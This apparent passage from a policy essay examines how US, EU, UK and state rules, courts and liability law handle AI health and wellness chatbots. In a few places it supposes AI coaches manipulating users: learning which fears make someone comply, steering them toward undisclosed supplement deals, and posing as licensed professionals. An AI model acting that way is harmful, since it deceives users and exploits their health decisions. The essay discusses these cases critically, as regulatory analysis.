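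A disclaimer leaves the instruction in place. "Reduce your dose, but talk to your doctor" still tells the user to reduce the dose, and the user can do that tonight without ever talking to a doctor. Many people in KFF's poll didn't follow up with a doctor after asking AI for advice.

This is consistent with the wellness guidance, even though that guidance lets an app suggest seeing a doctor. In the heart-rate notification, the app's only recommendation is to see a doctor. If the app added "and skip your tablets until then", the referral wouldn't make that instruction safe. A better design would leave out the instruction and say only that the readings are a reason to call the doctor who prescribed the medicine.

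### Comments and a pilot

The FDA received more than 500 comments on the paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, health providers and technology companies.

Provider groups want the companies that make generative AI medical devices to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that the makers are best placed to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). That is reasonable for software faults, because a doctor who sees one patient's chat can't know how often the same product gives bad advice, while its maker can search millions of conversations.

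The Chamber supports the two axes but wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on them. Otherwise, two companies could describe nearly identical products differently. It also wants FDA to count the harm of sending people to hospital unnecessarily as well as the harm of wrongly keeping them at home. It warns that sharp boundaries between categories would encourage companies to design around them instead of reducing risk. The wellness rules already create that incentive, since a company can avoid FDA oversight by removing the name of a disease from a message.

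The Chamber is less convincing when it asks FDA not to presume that software for patients is riskier. Its example is a tool that collects information for a future medical visit. Such a tool does carry less risk than one that recommends changing a medicine immediately, but the visit is a safeguard only if it happens.

TechTarget's *AMA urges greater oversight of AI mental health chatbots* reports that the American Medical Association has asked Congress to ban chatbots from diagnosing or treating mental health conditions, require ongoing safety monitoring of all health chatbots, and require clear labels on any advertising inside mental health chatbots.

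The FDA is already testing a version of the trade between early access and later evidence. Its Technology-Enabled Meaningful Patient Outcomes (TEMPO) pilot exempts participating companies from authorisation before release while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. The pilot could produce evidence that short laboratory tests can't. But without a comparison group, it couldn't distinguish the voice agent's effect on patients from regression to the mean and natural recovery.

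### Europe and Britain

The European Union's AI Act addresses influence more directly than US device law does. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the techniques materially distort people's behaviour, greatly reduce their ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. This is narrower than most philosophical accounts of manipulation, which don't require harm. An app that hides a payment from a supplement maker deceives its users, but the ban probably wouldn't apply if the supplement were harmless and cheap.

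The ban covers effects as well as aims, so a company can't defend itself by saying it never meant to distort anyone's choices. The Act's preamble also mentions harms that build up over time, which could in principle include compulsive exercise brought on by months of adaptive messages. Proving this would be difficult, because a regulator would have to show that the messages caused the change in behaviour and didn't just coincide with it.

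Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that the people assigned to oversee them can stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This duty suits a hospital, where a named clinician oversees the software, but its benefit to someone using a symptom checker alone at home is much less clear.

Whether an automated health coach counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act usually depends on the EU's medical device rules. Those rules also go by intended purpose, and they exclude software meant for lifestyle and wellbeing. An independent body generally has to assess software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions before it is sold, and AI that needs this assessment is high-risk under the AI Act. A sleep coach would normally fall outside both the medical device rules and the high-risk requirements,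 but the ban on manipulation would still apply.

The 2026 amendments to the Act delayed its high-risk requirements. For systems that the Act lists by use, such as emergency triage, the start date moved from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The medical device rules apply in the meantime, but the Act's specific duty on automation bias does not.

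British law also sorts software by the maker's intended purpose. Much medical software in Great Britain falls into the lowest-risk class, in which the maker declares that the software meets the requirements and no independent body assesses it. In September 2025, the British medicines and devices regulator set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

### State laws

US states have acted faster than Congress, mostly on chatbots that pose as professionals or offer therapy. A California law in force since January 2026 forbids AI products from suggesting that they hold a health professional's licence or that a licensed person is giving the advice. The law removes one misleading reason to trust a chatbot, but it doesn't affect the fluency and friendly tone that also persuade people.

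In August 2025, Illinois barred AI from providing therapy but let licensed therapists use it for tasks such as paperwork. The ban protects people from bad automated therapy, but it may leave some without help, particularly those who can't afford a therapist.

Utah's 2025 law on mental health chatbots comes closest to addressing hidden motives. The chatbot must disclose that it is AI, and the company can't sell users' health information. The company must also label advertisements in the conversation and can't use what people type to target advertisements at them. A similar rule for fitness and nutrition coaches would address the undisclosed supplement deal without requiring anyone to prove that the supplement did harm.

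### What a court can examine

Courts can examine the exact advice one person received and what happened next, which regulators rarely see. Two lawsuits from 2026, *Winters* and *Wan*, make allegations about health advice from ChatGPT. OpenAI says publicly that its health feature supports medical care without replacing it and isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment.

A plaintiff who sues over a chatbot's health advice usually has to show that the company was careless or its product defective, and that this caused an injury. The chat log may show what the software wrote, but not that the user acted because of it. Someone who stayed at home with chest pain after asking a chatbot might have done so anyway. The company could also argue that the user left out an important symptom. The plaintiff could answer that users often do this, and that a well-designed product would have asked.

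US law is still unsettled on when a chatbot's words count as a product. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI proceed, but only where they concerned the app's design, not the ideas in its replies. That line could be hard to draw for health advice. A chatbot's failure to ask about chest pain looks like a design fault, while a wrong statement about heartburn looks more like content.

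European law will soon be clearer, because EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to adopt new liability rules that treat software, including AI, as a product. People injured by defective software that goes on sale after that date won't have to prove that the company was negligent, but they will still have to prove that the software was defective and that the defect caused their injury.

A disclaimer can help a company in court by showing that the user knew about a risk, which may make the user's reliance on the advice look less reasonable or reduce the damages. But in US product liability law, a warning generally doesn't excuse a dangerous design if a reasonable alternative was available. "AI can make mistakes" would be a weak defence if the company knew that its chatbot often failed to send people with a certain emergency to hospital and could have fixed this. A disclaimer is weaker still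 if the product undermines it. For example, a company can't easily argue that nobody should have believed its coach if it promoted the coach as a personal health expert.

Lawsuits also address only some harms. A family may sue after a death, but people are unlikely to hire a lawyer because they slept slightly worse for a year or stopped noticing when they were tired.

### The case for light rules, and what they miss

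The case for regulating everyday suggestions lightly is strong. A wrong bedtime message wastes part of an evening, and anyone can ignore it. If every sleep app needed a clinical trial, many would disappear or cost more, and the people least able to afford a human coach would lose the most. The benefits of these apps are small, as PEARL showed, but so are most of the risks. A regulator that spent its time on step counts would also have less time for software that recommends doses. Sorting products by intended use lets companies find out which rules apply without waiting for a regulator to judge each message.

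However, a tiny risk in each suggestion can add up to a large one. If one wellness message in 100,000 led to an injury and a user got three a day, the user's chance of injury over a year would be about 1.1%, and a product with 2.5 million users would cause roughly 27,000 injuries a year. These figures are invented, but the true ones would be hard to find because FDA doesn't expect companies to report injuries from wellness products.

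Checking messages one at a time can't reveal some effects, such as software learning which fears make a particular user comply, or a user gradually losing confidence in their own judgement. US wellness rules cover a product's claims and physical risks, and the FDA's proposed axes cover what each output directs the user to do and what could go wrong if it is mistaken. Testing whole conversations would be an improvement, but it would still miss a change that takes six months. The European ban could apply to such gradual influence, but only if it seriously harms someone or is likely to.

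Regulators could examine longer-term influence without approving every sleep app in advance. They could require large companies to report injuries, disclose what their software is rewarded for, and give independent researchers access to message histories, with users' consent. Researchers could then compare users who got adaptive messages with users who got fixed ones, and test both groups' unaided judgement after several months. This would cost companies money and create privacy risks, so it makes more sense for an automated coach with millions of users than for a small app with a bedtime alarm.
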